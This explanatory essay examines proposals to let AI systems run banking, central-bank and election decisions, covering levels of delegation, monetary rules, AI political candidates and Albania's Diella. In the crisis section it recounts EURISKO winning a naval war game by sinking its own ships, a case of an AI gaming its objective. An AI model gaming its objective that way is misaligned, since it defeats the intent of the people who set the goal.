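# Giving AI systems control of banking and elections: the proposals and the dangers

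## What does it mean to put an AI system in charge of a bank or an election?

A bank decides whether to grant a loan or release a payment. An election office decides whose name stays on the list of voters and how to interpret a smudged mark on a ballot. Software already makes some of these decisions, and some people have proposed that AI systems take over far more, even setting interest rates, holding public office and voting on citizens' behalf. This is called delegation, which means giving a system the authority to make decisions that take effect, rather than asking it for advice.

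In practice, an institution delegates one task at a time, on terms that vary by task. Whether a system is "in charge" depends on how many decisions it makes, how serious their consequences are, and who can still stop it.

### Four levels of delegation

The table sorts the possibilities into four levels. The examples are illustrations, and those at the fourth level are hypothetical.

| Level | In a bank | In an election |
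|---|---|---|
| 1. The system advises | A model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a loan officer decides | A model forecasts turnout, and officials decide how many booths each polling place gets |
| 2. The system proposes and a person approves | Software prepares a transfer to a supplier, and an employee releases it | Software lists voters who seem to appear twice, and a clerk cancels or keeps each entry |
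| 3. The system acts and a person can veto | Fraud software blocks a card payment, and staff can unblock it | Software accepts the signature on a postal ballot, and an official can still pull the envelope |
| 4. The system acts alone | A model sets the interest rate, and no committee can overrule it | A system counts the votes, and its total stands without any recount |

Level 1 is not strictly delegation, since the system has influence but no authority. Level 2 is harder to classify. The person formally makes the decision, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. A clerk with ten seconds for each name on the list may be approving names without really reviewing them.

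Level 3 also covers a wide range, because a veto's usefulness depends on how long people have to use it. Bank staff can unblock a card the next morning. But once an official has separated a postal ballot from its envelope, nobody can find that ballot again, because the secrecy of the vote depends on breaking the link between ballot and voter.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses another scale, which sorts systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In *The Mills Review* (2026), a review of the future of retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, Sheldon Mills applied the same five roles to financial firms. In his version, an approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, which is level 2, and an observer watches a system that acts continuously within agreed limits, which is roughly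 level 3. The other three roles mostly fall under advice. Mills's scale does not include systems that nobody watches, and he doubts that full autonomy would suit either current UK regulation or British public opinion.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a system that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. So evidence that a model is good at a task is not enough to settle how much autonomy it should have.

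### What banks, payment systems and central banks do

A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. A deposit is a debt that the bank owes to its customer, usually on demand, while a loan is a debt that the borrower owes to the bank and may take decades to repay. The bank earns most of its income from the gap between the interest it receives on loans and the interest it pays on deposits. Idle cash costs it money, so it holds only part of its deposits as liquidity, meaning cash or assets that it can turn into cash at once. On an ordinary day this is enough, because few customers withdraw much and others are paying money in.

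A bank with £100 million of deposits might keep £15 million in liquid form and the rest in mortgages. If customers withdraw £2 million, the bank can easily pay them. If they ask for £20 million, it has to borrow or sell mortgages in a hurry, probably for less than they are worth, and it can fail even though all its borrowers are paying on time. Depositors understand this, so a rumour may be enough to start a bank run, in which many of them withdraw at once because they fear the bank will run out of money. Deposit insurance exists largely to remove this reason to withdraw.

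A payment system moves money between banks. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank lowers the payer's balance and the second raises the recipient's. The two banks must then settle with each other, often through accounts they both hold at the central bank. Some systems add up many payments and settle only the difference. Others settle each payment within seconds, and the sender usually has no right to reverse it afterward. Banks rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so a bank that delays its own payments can leave others short of money.

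The central bank sets the short-term interest rate, which influences most other rates in the economy, often with the aim of meeting an inflation target. Raising the rate makes borrowing more expensive and slows spending, and lowering it does the opposite. In a crisis, the central bank also decides whether to lend to banks that have run short of cash, on what terms and against what collateral. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks and operate the payment system. "AI in charge of banking" could therefore mean anything from approving car loans to deciding which banks survive a panic.

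### The stages of an election

The details vary from country to country, but an election usually passes through six stages:

1. Officials compile the voter roll, the official list of people entitled to vote, and remove those who have died or moved away.
2. Voters cast their ballots, at a polling place, by post or in some countries online.
3. Officials decide which ballots to accept. At a polling place this means checking the voter's identity; for postal votes it may mean comparing signatures.
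4. People or machines count the accepted ballots and add up the totals.
5. Officials audit the result, ideally by checking a sample of paper ballots against the machine count.
6. The responsible authority certifies the result, which makes it official and allows the winner to take office.

A system could change the outcome at any of these stages, not only the count. Election errors are also harder to repair than banking errors. A bank that debits the wrong account can trace the entry and refund the customer, but an election office generally cannot remove an ineligible ballot once it has been counted. If a court finds a serious fault, the only remedy may be a new election.

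All of this concerns control of the election. Persuasion of voters is a separate subject, although it gets most of the public attention. Prathm Juneja made the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (2024), a guide for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental organisation. The guide treats election offices' uses of AI separately from those of campaigns, hackers and producers of misinformation. A faked video may change how a citizen votes, but the citizen still casts the vote and the office still counts it. The distinction is less clear in some cases. If an election office's chatbot gives out the wrong polling hours, the fault lies in the running of the election, whatever effect it has on anyone's opinions.

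### Fixed programs, learned models and agents

Automation in both fields is much older than today's AI. A conventional ballot scanner measures how much of each printed oval is dark and records a vote if the darkness passes a threshold that an engineer chose. Officials can read the rule, and before election day they can test the machine with a stack of ballots whose result they know. An older trading algorithm also follows rules that people wrote. It might sell 100,000 shares in 500 lots of 200 over the day and stop if the price falls by 3%.

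A learned model gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers supply the examples, such as ballot images with their correct readings, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs match. The model can then handle marks that no engineer anticipated. But the rule is spread across those numbers, and nobody can read it from them. Testing shows how the model handles the test cases but leaves some doubt about cases unlike them. Further training can also change the model's behaviour in cases where nobody intended a change.

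This is an obstacle in banking. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told an audience in Singapore that a bank which bases decisions on such models must control, explain and reproduce those decisions, and get both the figures and the law exactly right. He added that developers had not fully mastered any of this (Barr, 2025, *AI and Central Banking*).

Fixed programs can also be wrong, and an error in one repeats on every ballot. The line between fixed programs and AI is also unclear. Juneja defines AI broadly enough to include even simple statistical formulas, and so describes some ordinary ballot scanners as rudimentary AI. A report that "AI counts the votes" somewhere could therefore refer to either kind of program.

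A foundation model is a large general AI model on which developers build many different products. A bank that wants a tool for reading loan documents no longer has to train its own model, because it can rent access to an outside company's model, write instructions for it and connect it to the bank's files. In a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms said they ran internal processes on external foundation models, and 76% used models from OpenAI. Many competing firms therefore build their products on the same few models.

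An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a payment, to complete a task. The agent receives a goal and then usually works in a loop. A foundation model picks the next step, ordinary software carries it out (a database search, a form, a transfer), and the model reads the result before picking again. A loan model only returns a score, but an agent could request the missing payslip, check it, fill in the application and pay out the money.

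Hui Gong, a finance researcher at University College London, describes this as the third generation of financial automation. In the account that Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, gives, firms first automated rules, then predictions, and now whole workflows. He divides an agent into four layers: one gathers data, one reasons about it, one produces a proposed action, and one executes the action under controls such as approval steps, position limits, logs and an emergency stop. The level of delegation is a property of the last layer. Gong writes this as

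$$q = \Lambda(D;\, A,\, S)$$

where $D$ is the action that the agent proposes, $q$ is the action that actually reaches the market, $A$ is how far the agent may act without approval, and $S$ is how well people can observe and control it. The function $\Lambda$ stands for the firm's limits and checks. Two banks could run the same model and receive the same proposal to sell, and one would sell within a second while the other waited for a manager to come back from lunch.

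### Where AI was in use in late 2026

In October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which found that most responding firms used agents but few gave them much authority. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions while people decided on them and carried them out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments. Most of this use is level 1 on the scale above. The firms reported these figures themselves, and the detailed findings rest on 105 full replies. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the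 findings describe the participants, not the whole sector.

The large trading houses JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Gong considers this "bounded autonomy" the most likely arrangement in the near term.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reported. This seems to conflict with the British figure of 2%, probably because the two figures use different definitions. An agent that is allowed to file a document without asking has some autonomy, but "broad autonomy" requires much more.

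Banks automate more of their decisions than the 2% might suggest. Agents are only the newest kind of automation, and Barr recalled that US lenders were already using AI in consumer lending in 1997. The Stack reported that 55% of AI uses in the 2024 British survey involved some automated decision-making, and that about a quarter of those could make a range of decisions alone, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous cases. Much of that is level 3 or near it. Most of the models worked in areas where a mistake would have a small impact, which is presumably why firms were comfortable with them.

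Hong Kong's securities regulator does not insist on level 2 either. It wants controls in proportion to an agent's powers and potential impact, but does not require a person to approve every action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Of the institutions it surveyed in July and August 2026, 30% used agents, some of them in activities related to trading. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reported that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, though SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, took part in that research.

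Central banks use AI a lot, mainly for office work. The Bank of England has about 2,000 AI agents for 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000 agents, its chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. Barr's list of the Federal Reserve's uses included writing, research and translating old computer code, but not setting the interest rate.

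The evidence on elections is thinner and older. Juneja called the use of AI by election offices "still nascent" in 2024, though offices may well use it more now. He also drew a disproportionate share of his examples from the United States. He found AI mostly in tasks around the count: flagging doubtful entries on voter rolls, checking signatures on postal ballots, and matching fingerprints or faces. As of 2016, 35% of the election authorities in one survey collected such biometric data when they registered voters. How much control the system has depends on local procedure. A failed fingerprint match is only advice if a poll worker can still let the person vote, but it is close to a final decision if not.

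Machines have had the most authority for the longest time in counting votes, since a scanner's total stands unless someone orders a recount. Learned models could read ballots more accurately than older scanners, and Juneja cites tests with accuracy as high as 99.984%. If that is a rate per ballot, a count of a million ballots would still contain about 160 misreadings, and officials might struggle to explain any of them. Indonesia's Sirekap, a system that scans the result sheets from polling stations, caused controversy in 2024 over reported irregularities in its data. Juneja suggests that election offices consider running AI alongside their existing counting method. The learned model would then stay at level 1, while the much simpler scanner would remain at level 3, where it has been for years.

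## Who has proposed it, and what do they expect to gain?

Economists proposed using machines to run the money supply long before learned models existed, and activists have put software forward for public office since at least 2001. Some of these proposals are serious plans with worked-out arguments, while others are satire, art or advertising. Journalists do not always distinguish between them.

### Friedman's money rule

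The idea of replacing a central bank with a computer comes from Milton Friedman, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1976. His underlying proposal, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962), was a law instructing the Federal Reserve to increase the stock of money at a fixed rate of between 3% and 5% a year, which did not require a computer. The stock, which he defined as all cash outside commercial banks plus all deposits in them, would grow month by month, whatever was happening in the economy. Friedman cared less about the exact rate than about choosing one and keeping to it.

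The arithmetic comes from the quantity theory of money, which in terms of yearly growth rates is roughly

$$\pi \approx m + v - y$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $m$ is the growth of the money stock, $y$ is the growth of real output, and $v$ is the growth of velocity, the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. If output grows by 3% a year and velocity is steady, then 3% money growth keeps prices flat and 5% produces inflation of about 2%.

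One reason not to let experts raise $m$ when the economy weakens is delay. The extra money may arrive after the recession has ended, when it only pushes up prices, as the primer by Essential Scholars (2022) explains. Friedman put the average lag between money growth and inflation at about two years. Central bankers still worry about lags. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, told senators in April 2026 that a decision might take six to twelve months to reach the economy, according to Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*.

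Friedman's second reason was that each departure from steady money growth can look sensible by itself, so officials who judge cases one at a time overlook how the whole series affects people's expectations. He compared this to free speech. If people voted separately on each unpopular speaker, the majority would silence most of them, but if they voted once on all speakers together, they would probably choose free speech.

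By the 1980s Friedman had a third reason, which was that Federal Reserve officials pursue their own interests like everyone else. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that he had been naive to think good arguments would persuade the officials. If they only added 3% to the money stock each year, he said, the Federal Reserve would have no prestige, and people would notice that they "might as well replace it with a computer". He also thought it intolerable in a democracy that unelected people could cause a major inflation or recession.

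The computer was mainly a way to show how little the rule would leave for anyone to decide. Friedman kept using the example. In an interview that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published shortly before 2000, he described a machine that would print the same number of dollars every week. His ideal went further and needed no machine. The government would freeze the total of cash and bank reserves, abolish the Federal Reserve, and leave the rest to commercial banks, though he did not expect this to happen.

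Friedman gave his most careful version of the proposal in one of his last interviews, which Mankiw (2007) reproduced in *Mac or PC?*. He still favoured the computer, depending on its program, but conceded that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better than a fixed rate. He thought those occasions were rare, and that the computer would have prevented disasters like the depression of the 1930s. The gain he expected was protection against the worst outcomes, even if that meant missing some of the best ones.

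Walter Heller, formerly President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, replied that nobody should lock a car's steering on a road known to turn. Hetzel's *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics* describes this as the consensus at the time.

Friedman gave an example of such a turn in his 1984 talk. Banks had begun to offer new accounts that paid interest, people held more money in them, and by his estimate velocity fell by about 11%. A drop that large in $v$ more than cancels an $m$ of 3%, and under a fixed rule nobody would have had the authority to supply more money. Friedman adjusted his forecast for the change and still expected inflation of 6% to 8% by the end of 1984, but it was about 4%. If he could not predict velocity after decades of studying it, a legislature that fixed one number permanently would probably have struggled too.

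He did not consider the rule final, and hoped that experience would lead to better ones. In 2000 he told Taylor, in *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, that the Federal Reserve seemed to have installed an improved thermostat in the 1990s. That praise is awkward for his argument for a rule, since officials were using their discretion throughout that decade.

### Rules that set an interest rate

Central banks now mostly steer the interest rate and let the quantity of money follow. The best-known rule for this comes from John Taylor, the economist who conducted that interview. In its original form it is

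$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,g$$

where $i$ is the interest rate that the central bank should set, $\pi$ is inflation, and $g$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. With inflation at 4% and no output gap, the rule gives a rate of 7%. If a recession then takes output 2% below its sustainable level, the rate falls to 6%.

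Norbert Michel (2026), an economist at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to make the Federal Reserve set its interest rate by a rule of this general kind. Like Friedman, he thinks having a rule is more important than its details. The main gains he expects are that households and firms could predict policy and that politicians would find it harder to influence.

Central bankers object that they need discretion in emergencies. Michel answers that they had plenty of it after the 2008 financial crisis, which was followed by a long slowdown, and after the 2020 shutdowns, which were followed by high inflation. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because both episodes might have gone worse under a rule. He would have to show what a particular rule would have prescribed and what would have happened next. His point about accountability is better. Congress could have provided the emergency support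 itself, and voters would then have known whom to blame.

A formula still requires some judgment. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, so somebody has to estimate it, and changing the estimate by one percentage point moves the interest rate by half a point. Some of the argument about interest rates would shift to the inputs.

### Letting a model set the rate

At Warsh's hearing on 21 April 2026, Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota remarked that "we should just have an AI Fed chairman" because it would be completely neutral, then immediately added an exception for the people who put the information into the algorithms. The remark seems to have been an aside, and his office left it out of its press release, *Cramer Questions Federal Reserve Chair Nominee Kevin Warsh at Banking Hearing*, which quotes his other questions at length. Michel doubted that Cramer was serious but welcomed the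 idea, which he likened to Friedman's computer. He also quoted Dominic Pino of the *Washington Post*, who responded "Yes!"

However, putting a published rule in charge is very different from putting a learned model in charge, because anyone can check the rule. Two economists who agree on inflation and the output gap will get the same interest rate from Taylor's formula, and a reporter can see the same afternoon whether the central bank has departed from it. Congress can also debate whether one of the formula's 0.5 coefficients should be 0.7.

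A learned model would give Congress no such number to debate, because nobody can read its rule, and its answer to 4% inflation might depend on how somebody worded the question. Putting a model in charge is therefore more like appointing a new official than adopting a rule. Unlike a fixed rule, the model might cope with a surprise such as the fall in velocity, but it would do so by using discretion, which Friedman wanted to abolish.

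In his 1962 book, Friedman also objected to a law that would simply tell the central bank to keep prices stable. Because the bank does not control prices directly, he thought it would have too much leeway in choosing its actions, and responsibility for the results would be unclear. The objection also fits an AI system instructed to keep inflation at 2%, since it would have the same sort of mandate.

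An AI system could also carry out a published rule. Platformonomics' satirical *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026) describes such a system. In a mock press release, President Trump nominates an agent called Monet47 to chair the Federal Reserve. The agent follows a version of Taylor's rule, normally moves the rate by no more than half a percentage point per meeting, and has to justify every deviation. Its code is public. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, can take back control if it sends Congress a report and a recap video that includes dancing.

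Charles Fitzgerald has made some version of this pitch every four years, and he does appear to believe that a consistent and transparent algorithm would do better than political appointees. When a reader set up a live version in ChatGPT, Fitzgerald noticed that it overstated the current interest rate by a full point, which he blamed on its data cutoff.

Blockworks' newsletter article *SimFOMC* suggests letting a simulation of the rate-setting committee make the real committee's decisions. Two economists had built the simulation so that policymakers could rehearse decisions. Under the proposal, the public could read every debate, the simulated committee could sit permanently and respond to each new piece of data, and presidents could appoint simulations of famous past central bankers. The article is half joking and does not explain who could overrule the simulation.

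The least ambitious scheme is closer to something a central bank could try. *Using AI, algorithms, and free market principles to help the Fed* (2026), a blog post, proposes a system to "support (not replace)" the committee. The system would start from the interest rate path that financial markets expect and adjust it only when there is strong evidence. The committee would still decide, so this is level 1, advice.

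### Software as a candidate

The earliest AI politicians were art projects. In 2001 a group of artists in Gdańsk ran a virtual woman, Wiktoria Cukt, for president of Poland under the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". In 2022 a Danish artists' collective made a chatbot the leader of its Synthetic Party. Other campaigns were presented as practical politics, but they received few votes.

| Campaign | Office sought | Person who would have held the office | Result |
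|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | New Zealand parliament, planned for 2020 | None | Never on a ballot |
| "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 votes, third place |
| AI Steve | UK parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 votes in the primary |

Nick Gerritsen, an entrepreneur in Wellington, and his colleagues designed SAM to collect New Zealanders' views and represent them. SAM could not have stood for the country's parliament itself, because candidates must be enrolled voters. Matsuda wanted a system that would receive and evaluate residents' requests. Endacott, who chaired the company behind AI Steve, offered voters a chatbot that would discuss policy with them at any hour, while he would sit in the House of Commons himself. His campaign also advertised his product.

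Miller made the most radical promise, that a program called VIC ("virtual integrated citizen") would do the governing and he would act as its human face. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector and that a program cannot be one. Local officials allowed Miller himself to run.

In law, the candidate in each campaign that reached a ballot was an ordinary human who promised to listen to software or obey it. Such a promise is hard to enforce. If Miller had become mayor, he could have ignored VIC from his first day, and voters could have done nothing about it until the next election. He might also have lost VIC against his will and needed a replacement to keep his promise. He had built VIC on ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign because it considered the campaign a breach of its usage policies.

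Surveys suggest more interest than these results do. In 2019, IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans would want algorithms to do some of the governing. But that answer is easy to give when there is no actual candidate to vote for, and AI Steve won well under 1% of the vote in Brighton.

### Diella, the Albanian minister

Diella, the one AI system with a seat in a national cabinet, works in public procurement, the process by which a government chooses the firms that build its roads and supply its hospitals. Although procurement is neither banking nor elections, Diella is still the closest real case, because a national government gave software a public office and promised it authority over public money.

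Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The chatbot directed people to the right service, and the website's ordinary software produced the documents.

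In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system, would join his cabinet. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which would become 100% free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise the system or protect it from manipulation.

A presidential decree authorised Rama to oversee the creation and operation of a virtual minister, so responsibility stays with him despite Diella's title. On 18 September he played parliament a video speech by Diella, and the opposition protested so loudly that the session ended after 25 minutes, without the usual debate. Rama's 82 Socialist members approved the new government. The opposition did not vote, and one of its leaders called Diella a propaganda fantasy.

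It is also unclear whether Diella has ever chosen the winner of a tender. The government planned to hand over procurement tasks gradually, and it has documented Diella working only as an assistant on a website, which is level 1 on the scale of delegation. Awarding contracts without approval would be level 3 or 4.

Rama has a serious argument. In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, and that Albania is "a country of cousins". Albania has 2.3 million inhabitants, so an official who evaluates bids may well know some of the bidders, and even an honest one will come under pressure. Rama also wants Albania to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects progress against corruption first.

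The argument was soon weakened when prosecutors began investigating AKSHI, the agency that had built the system, over allegations that it had rigged tenders. By January 2026 its director and deputy director were under house arrest, though they had not been charged. The investigation was still going on when Diella completed a year in office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

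Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, concludes that Diella was a smokescreen for embezzlement from the start. That goes further than the reported allegations, which concern the agency's contracts, not Diella's output. Still, the affair exposes a gap in Rama's reasoning. Software can't take bribes, but the people who write its instructions and choose its data might, and they could adjust the criteria to favor a particular firm before the system sees any bids.

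Diella may also lose the likeness of Anila Bisha, the actress who supplied its appearance and voice. Bisha says that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant. The contract expired at the end of 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. She is seeking €1 million, a claim the government calls absurd. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed her case to proceed.

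In late 2026 Diella still had its ministerial title. On 25 September Rama defended the project at the UN General Assembly as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. A chatbot can plausibly make services more accessible, which is a much more modest aim than making tenders incorruptible.

### The general case for delegation

Hardly any of these people want a system to have full, unsupervised control. Friedman wanted the legislature to choose the rule and expected later generations to improve it. Michel wants to limit officials, and even the parody of an AI chairman includes an override. Miller's campaign and the Blockworks article come closest to proposing complete AI control, but neither explained how it would work. The benefits the proposals share are therefore best read as arguments for levels 2 and 3.

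Speed is the most obvious benefit, but its value depends on the task. Fraud software has to judge a card payment before the money leaves the account, which is too fast for an employee to review it. A model could also revise an interest rate every hour, but this would help little if each change takes most of a year to affect the economy. Elections involve both urgent and less urgent tasks. Voters want a result on the night, but a doubtful entry on the voter roll can usually wait until a clerk has telephoned the voter.

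Delegation could also make decisions more consistent. Two officials may judge the same signature differently, and one official's judgment may change by the end of a long shift. A fixed program treats identical cases the same way, as does a learned model if its operator freezes the version and removes any randomness from its answers. Unlike with a human official, an auditor can then rerun a disputed loan application or ballot envelope to check whether the system makes the same decision.

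The benefit that defenders emphasize most, with good reason, is resistance to bribes and political pressure. Senators spent much of Warsh's hearing asking whether the president had demanded lower interest rates from him, which he denied. If the law prescribed a formula for setting rates, a president would have less reason to make such a demand. Similarly, having a machine apply published criteria would give some protection to an election official whose party wants certain ballots rejected.

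But the pressure then moves to whoever can change the system. Congress must vote publicly to change a rule it has written into law, whereas one engineer may be able to change a model's behaviour with new instructions that nobody outside the organisation sees. This part of the case therefore supports published rules much better than learned models, even though Rama and Cramer both used it to argue for AI.

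Finally, software could make it easier to take part. Few citizens have time to read a bill, and few savers can pay for an adviser. SAM, the Tama campaign and AI Steve all promised that anyone could be heard, including people who cannot attend meetings. César Hidalgo hopes for the same benefit from "augmented democracy", in which software votes on each citizen's behalf. But much of this gain is possible without delegating the vote, because a chatbot that explains a bill already saves a voter most of the effort.

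## Could an AI system run a central bank through a crisis?

Most plans to automate a central bank focus on setting the interest rate, which a committee usually does eight times a year using familiar data. In a crisis, the central bank may have one weekend to decide whether to save a large bank, with many of the facts missing and under laws that weren't written for the situation. An AI system that sets rates well could still handle a crisis badly, and almost all the evidence of competence so far is about setting rates.

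### Which official tasks suit AI

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), the economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada try to sort official tasks by how well they suit AI. They first divide financial regulation into two parts. Microprudential regulation deals with everyday matters, such as whether a particular bank manages its risks and treats its customers honestly. Macroprudential regulation is meant to stop the whole system from breaking down, and to repair it if it does.

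Everyday bank supervision suits AI well. Banks record every transaction, so there is plenty of data. The rules rarely change while a supervisor works on a case, and a mistake usually affects one firm, which can appeal. Crisis prevention has none of these advantages. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, each crisis differs from the last in its details, and a badly handled one can cost trillions of dollars.

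Danielsson and Uthemann turn this contrast into six criteria, which the table applies to three tasks. They rated fraud screening and rescuing a large bank. They did not rate setting interest rates, so the middle column is only an interpretation of their criteria.

| Criterion | Fraud screening | Setting the policy rate | Rescuing a large failing bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much relevant data exists? | Ample | Decades of decisions, but few in emergencies | Very little |
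| How much can the rules change during the task? | Hardly at all | Little in normal times | Completely |
| How clear is the objective? | Clear | Mostly clear, though goals can conflict | Complex |
| How many authorities take part? | One | One | Several |
| Is it clear who is responsible? | Mostly | Yes | Often not |
| How costly is a mistake? | Slightly | Moderately, or severely in a crisis | Severely |

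Feedback explains much of the difference. A bank that blocks a card payment often learns within days whether it was fraudulent, and can use thousands of such results to improve its model. A committee that raises interest rates waits months to see the effect, and never finds out what a different rate would have done. Officials who rescue a large bank may never face a similar case again.

The size of the failing bank also matters. For a small bank the objective is clear and one authority is mostly in charge, so Danielsson and Uthemann rate the consequences of an error as moderate. They think AI could help by comparing ways to close such a bank and finding the cheapest. The failure of a large bank involves finance ministers, foreign regulators and courts, who may disagree about what a good outcome would be.

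### Writing down the objective

An AI system needs a clear objective, and "financial stability" is too vague. Danielsson and Uthemann illustrate the problem with EURISKO, a program that entered a naval war game in the 1980s. It won partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The rules did not forbid this because human admirals had never needed such a rule. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, and eventually made it clear that the program and its creator were no longer welcome.

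A central bank could run into the same problem. Suppose it tells an AI system to prevent any large bank from failing. The system could do this by guaranteeing all of those banks' debts. That would expose the public to unlimited losses and give the banks a strong incentive to take excessive risks. If the central bank then capped the use of public money, the system might stay under the cap by letting smaller banks fail. The central bank could prohibit that too, but each new rule would cover only the cases somebody had already thought of.

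Today's language models are less literal than EURISKO. Danielsson and Uthemann found that ChatGPT gave a sensible answer when they asked whether admirals may sink their own ships, though its training data probably included the EURISKO case. A defender of delegation could fairly say that a modern model would understand what a central bank meant by stability, even if the instruction was badly worded.

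In a large rescue, officials decide as they go how to divide the losses between shareholders, creditors and taxpayers. They sometimes change the law too, as Switzerland did with emergency measures when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts tend to accept the suspension of a law that stands in the way of ending a crisis. An AI system that had to obey the law as written would have ruled out such a rescue, but few parliaments would knowingly give software the power to set the law aside.

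### How banks would respond to a predictable rule

Even a well-chosen objective may lead to a rule that stops working once people know about it. Suppose a central bank learns from a model trained on past failures that banks with at least 10% of their assets in liquid form almost never fail, so it stops worrying about those banks. A bank that wants to take more risk now holds 10.1% and picks the riskiest assets that still count as liquid. Soon the ratio no longer separates cautious banks from reckless ones, even though it fitted the old data well.

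Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1974 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. A famous example is the past link between high inflation and low unemployment. When governments tried to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, workers and firms changed how they set wages and prices, and several countries ended up with inflation and no extra jobs.

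A rescue rule could do more damage than an interest-rate rule. If banks can predict that the central bank will lend whenever a certain market falls by 5%, they can keep less cash of their own, and a rule that would have contained the last crisis then makes the next one larger. Michel wants an interest-rate rule to be predictable, but predictability is a weakness in a rescue rule because a bank might gain a great deal from knowing exactly when the central bank will step in.

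Banks may be able to exploit a learned model even though nobody can read its rule. Danielsson and Uthemann expect regulators and banks to rent their models from the same few companies. A bank with access to a similar model could test it overnight on thousands of simulated crises, which it could not do with a human governor, and see when the model starts to recommend a rescue.

This problem is less serious for interest rates, because central banks have changed them many times. A model trained on many policy changes can learn how people reacted to them, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect such a model to do much better than the older statistical ones. But central banks have rescued few large banks, and each rescue changed what bankers expected the next time.

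### What a record from calm years proves

A central bank would probably give an AI system minor tasks first and hand over harder ones as the system proved reliable. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, consider this seemingly prudent approach a trap, which they call AI wrong-way risk. They compare it to the Peter principle, according to which an organisation keeps promoting a competent person until that person reaches a job they can't do. The bank comes to trust the system on tasks with plenty of data, then puts it in charge of a crisis, for which there is very little.

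A simple calculation shows how slowly experience would expose the problem. If a crisis occurs in one year out of 43, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that a system works for ten years without meeting one is

$$\left(\frac{42}{43}\right)^{10} \approx 0.79$$

After 30 years, the chance is still about 49%. During that time, a system that would handle a crisis well and one that would handle it terribly could have identical records, so more calm years would not help the central bank tell which one it had.

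The central bank could instead test the system on hypothetical crises, as Danielsson and Uthemann recommend. These tests would catch some faults, particularly obvious ones. But the test designers have to decide how bankers and politicians will behave when frightened, which nobody knows in advance. A system may pass because it shares the test designers' assumptions.

### The simulated Federal Reserve

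The best evidence that AI could do part of a central bank's job comes from the simulated Federal Open Market Committee that Blockworks suggested putting in charge. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) represented each of the committee's twelve voting members with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each agent received a profile of the real member, including career and known policy leanings, and the unrevised economic figures available at the time. It then proposed an interest rate. The agents discussed the economy, then the rate, and voted on a proposal from the simulated chair. If a majority dissented, the committee's median preference became the decision.

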